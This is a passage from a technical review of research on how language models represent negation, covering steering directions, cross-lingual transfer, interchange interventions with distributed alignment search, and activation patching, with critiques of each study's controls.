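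The table shows the percentage of additions that succeeded on held-out sentences, then the percentage of removals that did. English sentences were translated into Vietnamese, and all others into English.

| Source language | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.9 / 77.0 | 98.0 / 88.0 | 99.0 / 95.0 | 90.9 / 92.7 | 98.0 / 93.0 | 94.9 / 91.0 |
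| Vietnamese | 65.0 / 81.8 | 83.0 / 95.9 | 93.0 / 97.0 | 78.0 / 95.9 | 97.0 / 93.9 | 86.0 / 74.5 |
| French | 82.0 / 99.0 | 92.0 / 94.0 | 84.0 / 100.0 | 60.0 / 98.0 | 95.0 / 98.0 | 87.0 / 95.0 |
| Chinese | 85.0 / 95.5 | 99.0 / 97.9 | 98.0 / 96.9 | 97.0 / 95.7 | 99.0 / 94.5 | 95.0 / 95.8 |

Random directions of the same length almost never worked. Over five random draws, the median addition rate was 0% in every model and language, and the median removal rate was at most 8%. Nguyen and colleagues infer that a random disturbance can make a model drop a negation but not insert one, which makes addition the more demanding test.

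The directions also worked across languages. The English direction added negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removed it in 77% to 99%, depending on the model and source language. In Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5 9B, it succeeded in at least 88% of cases in each of the other three languages. Transfer was weaker in some other cases. For example, Llama's French direction removed only 43% of English negations. Directions from different languages had cosines between 0.48 and 0.82, so they were quite similar but not identical.

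A direction that encoded only the English word "not" would not transfer this well. But the direction could still encode just the presence of a negation word in some language, which is simpler than the operation itself. The researchers' experiments with sparse autoencoders suggest that this may be enough for steering to work. In Gemma 3 4B, a single feature was active mainly at negation words. In 150 negated English sentences, it was active on "not" 132 times and on "cannot" 18 times, and on neither word in the affirmative sentences. Steering with this feature's direction alone succeeded in at least 91% of cases in all four languages, both for adding negation and for removing it.

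The best feature in Qwen3.5 9B was active both at negation words and at later words in the sentence, and it removed at least 93% of negations. The best feature in Llama 3.1 8B was active mostly at words affected by a negation and was less reliable, removing only 57.1% of Vietnamese negations. Only a small fraction of the features that the researchers tested had a strong effect, and these three were the best they found in each model.

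A model can translate a negated sentence by recognising that the source is negative and writing a negative sentence in the target language, without working out what follows from it. A direction that controls this step may differ from the one that turns an entailment into a contradiction.

Negation and antonymy appear to be connected in some of the Chinese examples. In 44 cases, the models translated a negated Chinese sentence with an English antonym or a negative prefix, such as "unclear" or "unwilling", instead of "not". Subtracting the negation direction reversed the meaning in 30 of them (68.2%). For example, "This projector is unclear" became "This projector is clear", and "Colleagues rarely order takeout" became "Colleagues often order takeout".

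The result shows that the direction affects more than the model's choice of the word "not" in English. But the researchers steered the activations on a Chinese source that contained an explicit negation, so the steering may have removed that negation before the model chose any English words. To show that negation and antonymy share a direction, they would have to steer sentences that contain an antonym and no negation word.

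Nguyen and colleagues also applied the English directions from three of the models to Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, without adjusting the layer or strength. Addition succeeded in at least 85.6% of cases and removal in at least 88.0%. On longer, more natural sentences in the original four languages, Gemma 3 4B still succeeded in 91% to 95% of additions and about 99% of removals. Llama was less consistent, and its success rate for addition ranged from 58.4% in Vietnamese to 85.6% in English.

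Probes trained on the same data identified a sentence's polarity perfectly in the middle layers and remained accurate over a much wider range of layers than the one where steering worked best. A layer can therefore contain clear information about negation without being a good place to control it.

### Why Gemma 3 4B responded in one study but not the other

Steering never changed Gemma 3 4B's label in the NLI study. In the translation study, it added a negation to 98% of English sentences and removed one from 88%.

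Aljaafari and colleagues suggest that the operations may be well organised in Gemma's activations but hard to control with a single direction. They point out that the model's MLPs contribute most to the label and that its logit difference rises, dips and rises again across the layers. The translation results make it unlikely that Gemma 3 4B is hard to steer with single directions in general.

The push in the NLI study was probably too small for Gemma. This is an inference from the two papers' published numbers, since neither paper discusses the other's findings. Aljaafari and colleagues applied the same three strengths to a direction of length one in every model, although the activation differences vary enormously in size. The next table compares the strongest push, 20, with the estimated typical size of an operation's differences within its own subspace, at the late layer where each model's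 selectivity peaked. The last column shows the forward flip rate for the mean-difference direction, averaged over the six operations.

| Model | Typical size of a difference | Push of 20 relative to that size | Average forward flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.7 | 7.4 times | 57% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 4.9 | 4.0 times | 53% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 12.9 | 1.5 times | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.4 | 0.5 times | 0% |

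The models respond in exactly the order of the relative push. (The sizes are square roots of the published figures, which appear to be squared lengths because their ratios match the selectivity formula. If they are plain lengths, the gap between Gemma and the others is larger still.)

A coordinate that Nguyen and colleagues found in Gemma 3 4B could weaken the push further. It accounts for 85.5% to 92.6% of the squared length of the model's negation directions, but removing it changed the flip rates by only 0.4 percentage points on average. If it makes up the same share of the NLI directions, the rest of a unit vector has a length of only 0.27 to 0.38, and a nominal push of 20 would have an effective size between 5 and 8.

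The translation study avoided this problem by multiplying the full mean difference, so it added a larger vector in models with larger differences. But the effect still depended on the multiplier: at layer 4 of Gemma 3 4B, twice the mean difference added a negation to only 9.2% of English sentences, four times did so in 96.9%, and six times in 67.3%. If twice the difference is often too weak, half of it could easily have no visible effect.

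Other researchers have had the same problem with fixed strengths. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered models towards concepts such as Paris. Larger Qwen3 models seemed easier to steer at a fixed strength, but adding the raw direction displaced the activation by 12% to 27% of its length, with no steady relation to model size. When they set the push as a fraction of each activation's length, and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, the trend with model size was no longer significant. Xenos and colleagues likewise scale their pushes to the length of each token's activation.

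*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that the length of the last prompt token's activation varies much more from input to input in Gemma models than in Llama or Qwen models. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering must be strong enough to overcome what the model would otherwise do, but not so strong that it takes the activations outside their normal range. If the right strength varies between inputs, no single value will suit them all.

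The scale explanation has gaps. The sizes in the table come from one late layer per model, but the NLI study steered at every layer. The same change might have more effect at an earlier layer where the differences are smaller. The two studies also differ in task and token position. The NLI directions come from the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, while the translation directions come from the verb. The researchers added the translation directions throughout the source sentence, so later layers could pick up the change from many positions.

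Gemma's zero flip rate is so far poor evidence for Aljaafari and colleagues' claim that an operation can be geometrically distinct in a model yet hard to steer. Repeating the NLI experiment on Gemma with multiples of the full mean difference would largely settle the question.

### Scalar implicature

People who hear "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" often take it to mean that not all pets do, although the sentence is literally true even if all of them do. Linguists call this inference a *scalar implicature*. Its strength varies between word pairs. "Some" strongly suggests "not all", but "warm" only weakly suggests "not hot".

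In *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, Cho (2026) studied 121 such pairs in four models. Each item has a sentence with the weaker word ("Some pets"), a logical version with the stronger word ("All pets") and a pragmatic version that negates it ("Not all pets"). The steering direction is the pragmatic activation minus the logical one. Cho added it to the activation of the "some" sentence and checked whether the result resembled the pragmatic or the logical activation more.

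Steering every item with equal strength significantly increased the share of pragmatic interpretations in all four models, but it erased the differences between items. The correlation between the items' original and steered preferences was close to zero (−0.02 to 0.05). Cho then sorted the items into five grades by how strongly people draw each implicature and steered the higher grades more strongly, which raised the correlations to between 0.27 and 0.39. Cho concludes that the models encode graded sensitivity to implicature.

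The first result follows almost directly from the geometry. Write $a$, $p$ and $q$ for the activations of the "some", "not all" and "all" sentences. If $p$ and $q$ have equal length, the steered activation $a + \alpha v$ is closer in angle to $p$ whenever

$$(a + \alpha v)\cdot(p - q) = a\cdot(p-q) + \alpha\, v\cdot(p-q) > 0.$$

Since $v$ is built from differences of the form $p - q$, the last term will usually be positive, and a large enough $\alpha$ will then make the whole sum positive whatever the model does with the activation. In the graded condition, Cho chose the strengths to follow the human grades, so a graded outcome partly reproduces the grades used to set them.

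The experiment also does not test the model's behaviour. Cho shifted activations after extracting them but did not run the rest of the model on the shifted activations, and names the lack of behavioural judgements as a limitation. The pragmatic and logical sentences also differ by negation ("Not all pets" versus "All pets"), so the direction may represent ordinary negation rather than anything specific to implicature.

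### Contrastive directions compared with random ones

If the model itself uses a contrastive direction, later layers should respond to it differently from an arbitrary direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) tests this in six models, with directions for contrasts such as male and female, positive and negative sentiment, or two languages. The researchers gradually rotated an early-layer activation towards a direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the activation near the end of the model moved. Small rotations had little effect. The response grew beyond a certain angle, and in their example from Gemma 2 9B, this growth began at a smaller angle for the contrastive directions than for random ones.

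The main test in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* compares single directions with mixtures of two. The researchers describe how far a model must be pushed with an exponent $p$. If $p = 2$, a mixture is as effective as either direction alone, once each has been scaled for how sensitive the model is to it. If $p$ is larger, the single directions have a special status. By their formula, an equal mixture must go further than a single direction by a factor of about

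$$2^{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{p}}.$$

Contrastive directions had an average exponent of 2.42, which means an equal mixture would have to go about 6% further. Random directions had an average exponent of 2.03, which means it would have to go about 1% further.

The study also includes a stricter control. A uniformly random direction may be unlike anything that occurs in the model, so the researchers also tested directions made by averaging the differences between randomly paired activations. These directions vary in the same way as real activations but are not based on a shared concept. Their exponent was 2.05, close to that of the uniformly random directions. Nguyen and colleagues used only uniformly random directions, and their experiment would benefit from the stricter control.

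Wu and colleagues add a control for specificity. A direction for Paris must make Paris more likely relative to Tokyo, the direction for Tokyo must do the opposite, and random directions must do neither. An equivalent test for semantic operations would apply the negation direction to inputs where "not" changes a contradiction into an entailment. The negation direction should then favour "entailment", and a direction for the label "contradiction" should not. Aljaafari and colleagues' dataset contains no such inputs.

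Passing all these controls would show that a direction can change the output in the expected way, but not that the model normally relies on that direction to process negation. The added vector may activate later components that respond to it, even if an ordinary "not" affects the answer through a different mechanism. As *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* notes, interpretable steering alone does not establish that a direction corresponds to a feature of the model.

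This objection matters in practice because the strengths that worked for Nguyen and colleagues were at least twice the average difference that a real negation produces, and often four times. Subtracting that much from a negated sentence's activation pushes it well past the affirmative version, possibly to a point that no real sentence would produce.

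## Evidence from interchange: testing explicit accounts of entailment and negation

Steering often had to change activations more than a real "not" does. Interchange interventions instead use only activations that the model computed on another input. They can also test a more detailed claim than steering can, namely that the model reaches its answer through a particular series of steps.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

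An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. The researcher runs the model on the source and saves the activation at one location. The researcher then runs the model on the base, overwrites the activation at that location with the saved one, and lets the later layers finish the computation.

To predict how the answer should change, the researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the network adds the first two, stores the result, and then adds the third. Let the base input be 1, 2, 3 and the source input 4, 5, 6. If a location stores the sum of the first two numbers, copying its activation from the source into the base should produce 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The network normally answers 6 for the base and 15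 for the source, so an answer of 12 is strong evidence that the location stores that sum. An answer of 15 would suggest that it holds the source's final result.

The same method works for negation. In an example from *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026), the base prompt has the assumption "John did not visit PlaceA" and the claim "John visited PlaceA", so the claim is false. The source prompt can swap the two sentences, with the assumption "John visited PlaceA" and the claim "John did not visit PlaceA", which is also false. Suppose the model records the *polarity* of each sentence, +1 if it affirms the event and −1 if it denies it, and answers "true" when the two polarities agree. Copying only the part of the source's activation that supposedly holds the claim's polarity would then give the base a negative assumption and a negative claim, so the model should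 answer "true". Copying the source's answer could not produce this result, because the right answer to both original prompts is "false".

*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) applied the same logic to a multimodal model performing two actions in sequence. In one pair, the source had an intermediate value of 12 and a final answer of 11. The base's second action was to add three, so a successful swap would give 12 + 3 = 15. None of the 384 swaps in the main experiment produced the predicted answer, although they had some effect on the output.

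### Lexical entailment and negation in BERT

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, applied interchange to NLI. They built MoNLI, a dataset of 2,678 examples in which the premise and hypothesis differ by one noun. One noun is more general than the other, as in "The three children are not holding plants" and "The three children are not holding flowers". The premise and hypothesis both contain "not" in 1,202 examples, and neither has a negation affecting the noun in the other 1,476. Each sentence pair appears in both orders, so half the examples are entailments and half are neutral.

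A short algorithm solves every example:

1. Find the relation between the two nouns, and store it in a variable called *lexrel*.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the relation.
3. Return the result as the relation between the sentences.

After training on Bowman and colleagues' NLI data, BERT correctly labelled 94.4% of the examples without "not" but only 2.2% of those with it. It had apparently learned which nouns entail which but ignored the negation. After further training on some of the negated examples, it reached 90.0% on negated examples whose substituted nouns had not appeared in that training, with almost no loss on the original task.

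To test whether this model followed the algorithm, the researchers considered 36 locations: the two substituted nouns and a marker at the start of the input, each at 12 layers. Probes could recover *lexrel* from 34 of them. Swapping activations at all 36 for every pair of examples would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used a partial test to choose the most promising location, the hypothesis noun at layer 3. There they swapped activations for every ordered pair of examples, about 7 million in all. If the model follows the algorithm, a swap should reverse the answer when the two examples have different values of *lexrel* and leave it unchanged otherwise.

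The predictions did not hold across the whole dataset, so the researchers searched for subsets in which every swap between two members had the predicted effect. They found four, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If swaps had produced random answers, the expected number of subsets with more than 20 examples would have been below $10^{-8}$. This baseline is easy to beat, because swaps between similar sentences are likely to succeed or fail together. The four subsets together cover about 9% of MoNLI, and the largest contains only 13 of the dataset's 69 hyponyms (the more specific nouns). Geiger and colleagues take this narrow vocabulary as a sign that the subset is semantically coherent, and conclude that BERT at least partially implements the algorithm. But we would also expect a narrow vocabulary if the effects of the swaps depended on particular words and not on a general entailment relation.

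Larger subsets may exist. The researchers used a greedy search, examined only one location in full, and assumed that BERT stores *lexrel* in the same place for every example. They also swapped whole activations, which contain much more than the variable of interest.

Their 2021 study turned the method into a general test of *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing any of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as the matching swap inside the network. Geiger and colleagues tested this on artificial sentences that combine quantifiers, negation and modifiers, such as "every silly professor sells not every book". Their algorithm was a tree that finds the natural-logic relation between matching phrases and combines these relations step by step. BERT reached 88.5% accuracy on this data, and an LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46.3%. For almost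 every step in the tree, BERT's activations behaved like the algorithm's variable on a sizeable subset of examples. The LSTM's subsets were much smaller. Swaps were also far more selective than probes. For the relation between the two object phrases, such as "silly chair" and "chair", probes succeeded at nearly every location but swaps at only a few.

### Learning which part of an activation to swap

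A variable may occupy only part of an activation, and that part need not line up with individual coordinates. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a tiny network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are 1. It computes two activations,

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

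and answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). If $h_1$ held the first input, copying it from the source should turn the base's answer into "true". The copied value is 0.60 and the base's $h_2$ is 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, so the network still answers "false". Rotating the pair of activations by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that equal $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly. Swapping the first of these raises the sum to 1.88, and the network answers "true".

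*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns such a rotation from examples. For a variable $v$, let the columns of $B_v$ be perpendicular directions of length one that span a subspace. With $P_v = B_v B_v^{\top}$, DAS changes the base activation to

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + P_v\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

The term in brackets is an activation difference, and the formula adds only its component in the subspace. Gradient descent adjusts $B_v$ until the swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts, while the model's weights stay fixed. The operation subspaces from singular value decomposition instead capture the directions in which the differences vary most, whether or not those directions affect the answer.

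*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_j = y_j^{\text{cf}}\right].$$

Here $\hat{y}_j$ is the model's answer after swap $j$, $y_j^{\text{cf}}$ is the algorithm's prediction, and the bracketed term equals 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise.

With DAS, the MoNLI algorithm seemed to fit BERT perfectly, reaching an IIA of 100% in the best of three runs. At layer 9, in the activation of the marker from which BERT produces its label, the researchers found one subspace for the relation between the nouns and another for negation. But the relation subspace split almost perfectly into two parts that behaved like the identities of the two nouns, with an IIA of 97% to 98%. It apparently represented which two nouns the sentences contained rather than whether one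 entailed the other.

DAS does not always give this result. In a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, the subspace for "these two are the same" could not be split into object identities. The attempt scored about 50%, which is chance. The MoNLI result therefore matters for interpreting activation differences. Replacing "plants" with "flowers" may change an activation in a way that determines the label, even though the activation encodes only the new word and not the fact that it is more specific.

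DAS also has an unfair advantage over other methods, because it learns from the answers it is supposed to produce. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) measured this advantage on 29 grammatical tasks by testing how well each method could make the model produce arbitrary words, such as "dog" and "give", instead of the real answers. In Pythia 1B, swapping along the DAS direction moved the log-odds towards the source's answer by 10.74 on average, compared with 3.17 for the mean-difference direction. Subtracting each method's effect on the arbitrary words reduced these scores to 3.34 and 3.09, so most of DAS's advantage came from its ability to fit any answers.

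One of these tasks involves negation. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", but with "The athlete" as the subject it needs "some". Swaps in Pythia 1B showed the relevant information moving from the subject to "that" in early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in later ones. If all the negated sentences begin with "No", as the published example does, this information could be the identity of that word rather than negation.

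### The Polarity Composition account

Doan and colleagues designed their study to separate such possibilities, and it is the most direct interchange test of negation in language models that have had no extra training on the task. Their account describes each sentence by its content $z$ (who did what to what) and its polarity $p$. For assumption $i$ and claim $c$, it defines

$$m_i = \mathbf{1}[z_i = z_c], \qquad \rho_i = p_i\, p_c, \qquad r = \sum_i m_i\,\rho_i.$$

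The *match* $m_i$ is 1 if the two sentences describe the same event and 0 otherwise. The *relative polarity* $\rho_i$ is +1 if the polarities agree and −1 if they don't. The answer is "true" if $r = 1$, "false" if $r = -1$ and "unknown" if $r = 0$. The match works as a gate, since relative polarity affects the answer only when the events are the same.

| Assumption | Claim | $m$ | $\rho$ | $r$ | Answer |
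|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John visited PlaceA | John visited PlaceA | 1 | +1 | +1 | true |
| John did not visit PlaceA | John visited PlaceA | 1 | −1 | −1 | false |
| John did not visit PlaceA | John did not visit PlaceA | 1 | +1 | +1 | true |
| John did not visit PlaceA | John visited PlaceB | 0 | −1 | 0 | unknown |

The researchers gave seven open models prompts with one or three assumptions and a claim, and compared the logits of "T", "F" and "U". Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini Instruct and Gemma 3 12B exceeded 85% accuracy on every test. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B answered "T" almost regardless of the input. The researchers only had enough computing power to study the activations of Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, so their causal results apply to models that already behaved as the account predicts.

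In the first of three preliminary behavioural tests, the events matched, and Qwen3-8B compared polarities correctly in 100% of prompts and Phi-4 Mini in 93.3%. In the second, the events differed in subject, verb or object, and both models chose "unknown" 98.9% of the time. The third test used one matching assumption and two distractors about other events. Adding or removing "not" in the matching assumption changed the logit difference between "T" and "F" by 14.29 on average in Qwen3-8B, while the same edit in a distractor changed it by 0.39. Editing the matching assumption had 37.0 times as large an effect as editing a distractor in Qwen3-8B, and 15.3 times as large in Phi-4 Mini.

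The models therefore rely on the relevant assumption, although the distractors were easy to ignore because they shared no subject, verb or object with the claim. The tests don't show whether the models compute the polarities separately and then compare them, or map the words directly to an answer.

### Ruling out a copied answer

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which swaps to test. An easy selection can make almost any account look right. Suppose a researcher wants to find where the model represents the claim's polarity and uses only sources in which that polarity has changed. The source's answer and the predicted answer are then both always the opposite of the base's, so a subspace that holds only the final answer would pass every time.

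Doan and colleagues add sources for which the competing explanations predict different answers. The next table shows these predictions for the base "John did not visit PlaceA" with the claim "John visited PlaceA", whose answer is "false". The last three columns give the predicted answer after the swap, depending on what the subspace holds.

| Source assumption and claim | Source's own answer | Claim polarity | Assumption polarity | Relative polarity or final answer |
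|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not visit, did not visit | true | true | false | true |
| visited, did not visit | false | true | true | false |
| visited, visited | true | false | true | true |

Only a subspace that encodes claim polarity produces the answers true, true, false. A subspace that encodes the final answer gets the first row right and the other two wrong. In further controls, the base has no matching event, so its answer must stay "unknown" even if the source's answer is "true" or "false". For the match variable, some sources have the opposite answer to the one the base should give once its gate is open, so copying the source's answer fails there too.

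The researchers score each subspace by its lowest result on any control, which they call the confirmatory IIA. On the three rows above, a subspace holding the final answer would average 33% but score 0.

The controls for relative polarity are weaker. They rule out either polarity alone, but when the events match, the answer is always "true" for $\rho = 1$ and always "false" for $\rho = -1$. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish their relative-polarity subspace from the model's decision between those two answers.

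### What the swaps found

They trained a separate 64-dimensional subspace for each variable at every second layer, using 700 events for training and 150 others for the final test. They examined the last token of the claim and the token after "Answer:". The table shows the confirmatory IIA at the selected layer, in percent, with the layer in brackets.

| Variable | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, answer |
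|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim polarity | 77.0 (10) | 52.4 (16) | 88.1 (14) | 13.3 (22) |
| Assumption polarity | 68.3 (10) | 41.7 (16) | 70.2 (16) | 15.3 (22) |
| Relative polarity | 99.8 (12) | 99.4 (16) | 99.9 (18) | 99.3 (24) |
| Match | 88.4 (12) | 68.9 (16) | 90.7 (16) | 62.9 (22) |

The polarities of the individual sentences are clearest at the end of the claim and much weaker at the answer, especially in Qwen3-8B. Relative polarity peaks a few layers later and stays strong. This is consistent with the model first representing whether each sentence is negated, then comparing the two and keeping mainly the result. The polarity of the assumption also appears at the end of the assumption itself, four layers earlier and before the model has processed the claim.

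Claim polarity is better evidence about negation than relative polarity because it is closer to the semantic operation. Relative polarity has the highest scores in the table, but it could simply be the model's decision. Adding "not" to a claim always changes its claim polarity from +1 to −1, but the assumption determines whether the answer changes from "true" to "false" or from "false" to "true". In a balanced set of minimal pairs, the change in relative polarity would therefore cancel out of the mean difference, much like Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction, while the change in claim polarity would remain. The scores of 77.0% and 88.1% suggest that an activation difference can contain negation itself, separately from its effect on the answer.

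A successful swap shows that a subspace can control the answer, but the model might not normally depend on it. To test this, the researchers replaced the contents of each subspace with those from randomly chosen examples, and did the same with random subspaces of equal size. Disrupting a learned subspace at the end of the claim lowered accuracy by 35.7 to 59.6 percentage points more than disrupting a random one. The largest gap overall, 64.4 points, was at the answer token, for relative polarity in Qwen3-8B.

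In a further check, copying the same polarity from a sentence about a different event left the answer correct in 87.9% to 97.5% of cases, while copying the opposite polarity produced the predicted new answer in 76.6% to 94.9%. These swaps therefore do more than damage the model, and the polarity subspaces work across sentences with different names, verbs and objects.

### Combining the match and relative polarity

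The account also requires the match and the relative polarity to work together. To test this, Doan and colleagues began with a base whose answer was "unknown" because no assumption matched the claim. They copied an open gate from one source and a relative polarity from another, whose answer was also "unknown" because it had no match. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model gave the predicted answer.

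| Model and predicted answer | Better of the two single swaps | Both swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 Mini, false | 0.5 | 62.8 |
| Phi-4 Mini, true | 12.5 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, false | 0.7 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, true | 2.8 | 98.5 |

Both swaps together did far better than either one alone, so the two subspaces interact. But it isn't clear that the relative-polarity subspace has a stable meaning when the events don't match. In another experiment, the base always had a matching event, and the researchers copied only relative polarity. A source with the same relative polarity as the base should preserve the answer, and a source with the opposite one should reverse it. These are the success rates, in percent:

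| Source event | Source's relative polarity | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | same as base | 85.5 | 85.5 | 98.4 | 98.3 |
| Matching | opposite | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Not matching | same as base | 13.5 | 1.6 | 11.0 | 0.1 |
| Not matching | opposite | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

With non-matching sources, the model almost never kept the base's answer, even when the relative polarities were the same, so the near-perfect scores in the last row are not evidence of transfer. A likely cause is that in the training data, whenever the base had a matching event and the source did not, the source had the opposite relative polarity. DAS could therefore succeed by learning to reverse the answer for every non-matching source. The researchers acknowledge that they never trained on the combination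 that failed, and that a better subspace might exist.

This failure also weakens the combined test, where relative polarity again came from a source without a match. The near-zero scores for single swaps suggest that the predicted answer was usually the opposite of what opening the gate alone would produce. If so, a subspace that reverses the answer whenever the source has no match could pass the test without carrying any relative polarity. This explanation is an inference from the published results. The researchers conclude only that the experiment does not establish a relative-polarity code that works in every context. A model may not need such a code, because when nothing matches, the answer is "unknown" whatever the polarities are.

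### Other negations and natural sentences

The subspaces came only from sentences with "did not", so the researchers tested them without further training on "didn't", "never", "did not ever", "failed to" and "it is not the case that". For relative polarity, the confirmatory IIA was at least 98.3% when the source used "did not" and the base used another form. This shows that the subspace does not depend on the word "not". But a subspace for the final decision would transfer just as well to any sentence the model interprets correctly.

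The results for claim polarity are lower but more informative about negation. On sentences with "failed to", which has no negation word, confirmatory IIA at the end of the claim was 59.9% in Phi-4 Mini and 66.9% in Qwen3-8B, the lowest of the six forms in each model. The subspace apparently captures some of what "did not" and "failed to" have in common, but part of the subspace may be specific to the wording.

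To test the models on more natural text, the researchers used MNLI, a large NLI dataset. They found 155 groups of four examples in which the premise and hypothesis each appear with and without negation, and the labels follow the pattern the account predicts. Qwen3-8B labelled 80.2% of these 620 examples correctly and Phi-4 Mini 54.8%. The researchers also used 101 groups whose correct answer is always "unknown".

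At the answer token, copying the opposite relative polarity reversed the preference between "true" and "false" in 91.4% of cases in Qwen3-8B and 84.6% in Phi-4 Mini. Swapping the match changed a "true" or "false" answer to "unknown" in 77.9% and 88.9% of cases, but changed "unknown" to one of the other answers in only 63.9% and 65.7%. Relative-polarity swaps from the same sources rarely caused either change (5.2% to 14.0%), so the two subspaces have different effects.

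Transfer was much worse at the end of the claim, where copying the opposite relative polarity reversed the preference in only 41.4% of cases in Qwen3-8B and 62.0% in Phi-4 Mini. The success at the answer token is less informative, because an activation just before an answer has to contain whatever later layers need to produce it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) makes this objection to swaps of the whole activation and calls their success at that point "close to expected". Doan and colleagues swapped only 64 dimensions, but they had chosen those dimensions for their control over the answer. On natural sentences, then, there is good evidence for a transferable decision but only weak evidence for a transferable comparison of polarities.

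### Sentences the account cannot handle

The account treats two events as the same only if their subject, verb and object are identical. This works for proper names but not for quantified subjects. "No one visited PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false, but the formula gives "unknown" because the subjects differ. It would also give "unknown" for antonyms. "The engineer abandoned the project" rules out "The engineer completed the project", but the verbs differ. The formula also has no rule for prompts in which several assumptions match the claim or contradict each other.

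The MoNLI algorithm does handle one difference in content, between general and specific nouns, but the evidence for it comes from a model trained specifically on such examples. Interchange provides even less evidence about quantifiers. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, studied rules such as "All blue things are nice" in three models trained to answer questions about them. They replaced the activation of "nice" with that of "great" from another rule, then asked whether all blue things are great. This tests whether a model uses the new adjective, but not how it represents the quantifier, because both rules begin with "All".

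## Evidence from patching and ablating components: how "not" reaches the answer

Doan and colleagues swapped parts of the residual stream, so their results indicate where a sentence's polarity is available, but not which attention heads and MLPs put it there or pass it on. To identify them, researchers intervene on the outputs of individual heads and MLPs.

### Patching and ablating a component

*Component patching* is an interchange intervention on one attention head, one MLP or a whole layer of either. A researcher might take one head's output on "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and insert it while the model reads the same prompt with "not" in place of "indeed". If the model again answers "frog", the head's output on the "not" prompt carried part of the effect of "not". Ablation switches the component off, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over a dataset.

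Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend patching over ablation in most situations. Patching between two nearly identical prompts tests only what differs between them, whereas ablating a head might change the answer just because the head helps with grammar or topic.

Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that the two directions of patching test different things. Inserting un-negated activations into the negated run shows which components are necessary for the model's response to "not", while inserting negated activations into the un-negated run shows which are sufficient. Suppose a model prefers "dog" only if one head supplies "not" and another supplies "amphibian". Disrupting either head removes that preference, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If two heads do the same job, disrupting one may have no visible effect. Some models contain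 backup heads that become active when the usual ones fail. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

Patching a component affects everything downstream, so it doesn't show which later component used the patched output. *Path patching* limits the change to chosen routes through the model. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain it with a network of two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream. Giving every route its own copy of the input turns the computation into

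$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

Normally all four copies are identical. To test whether $f_1$ relies on what $f_0$ computed, a researcher replaces only $x_3$ with a different input. If the output doesn't change, that route is unimportant, at least on the dataset tested. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues stress that such findings generally don't carry over to other datasets. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and the way the prompt is altered can also change the conclusions.

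### Sinking an attention head

Language models tend to focus much of their attention on the first token of a text, which researchers call an *attention sink*. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this keeps a model from overmixing information between positions. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that the sink stores surplus attention and may contribute nothing to what a head computes. On this view, a head that attends to the first token is mostly idle.

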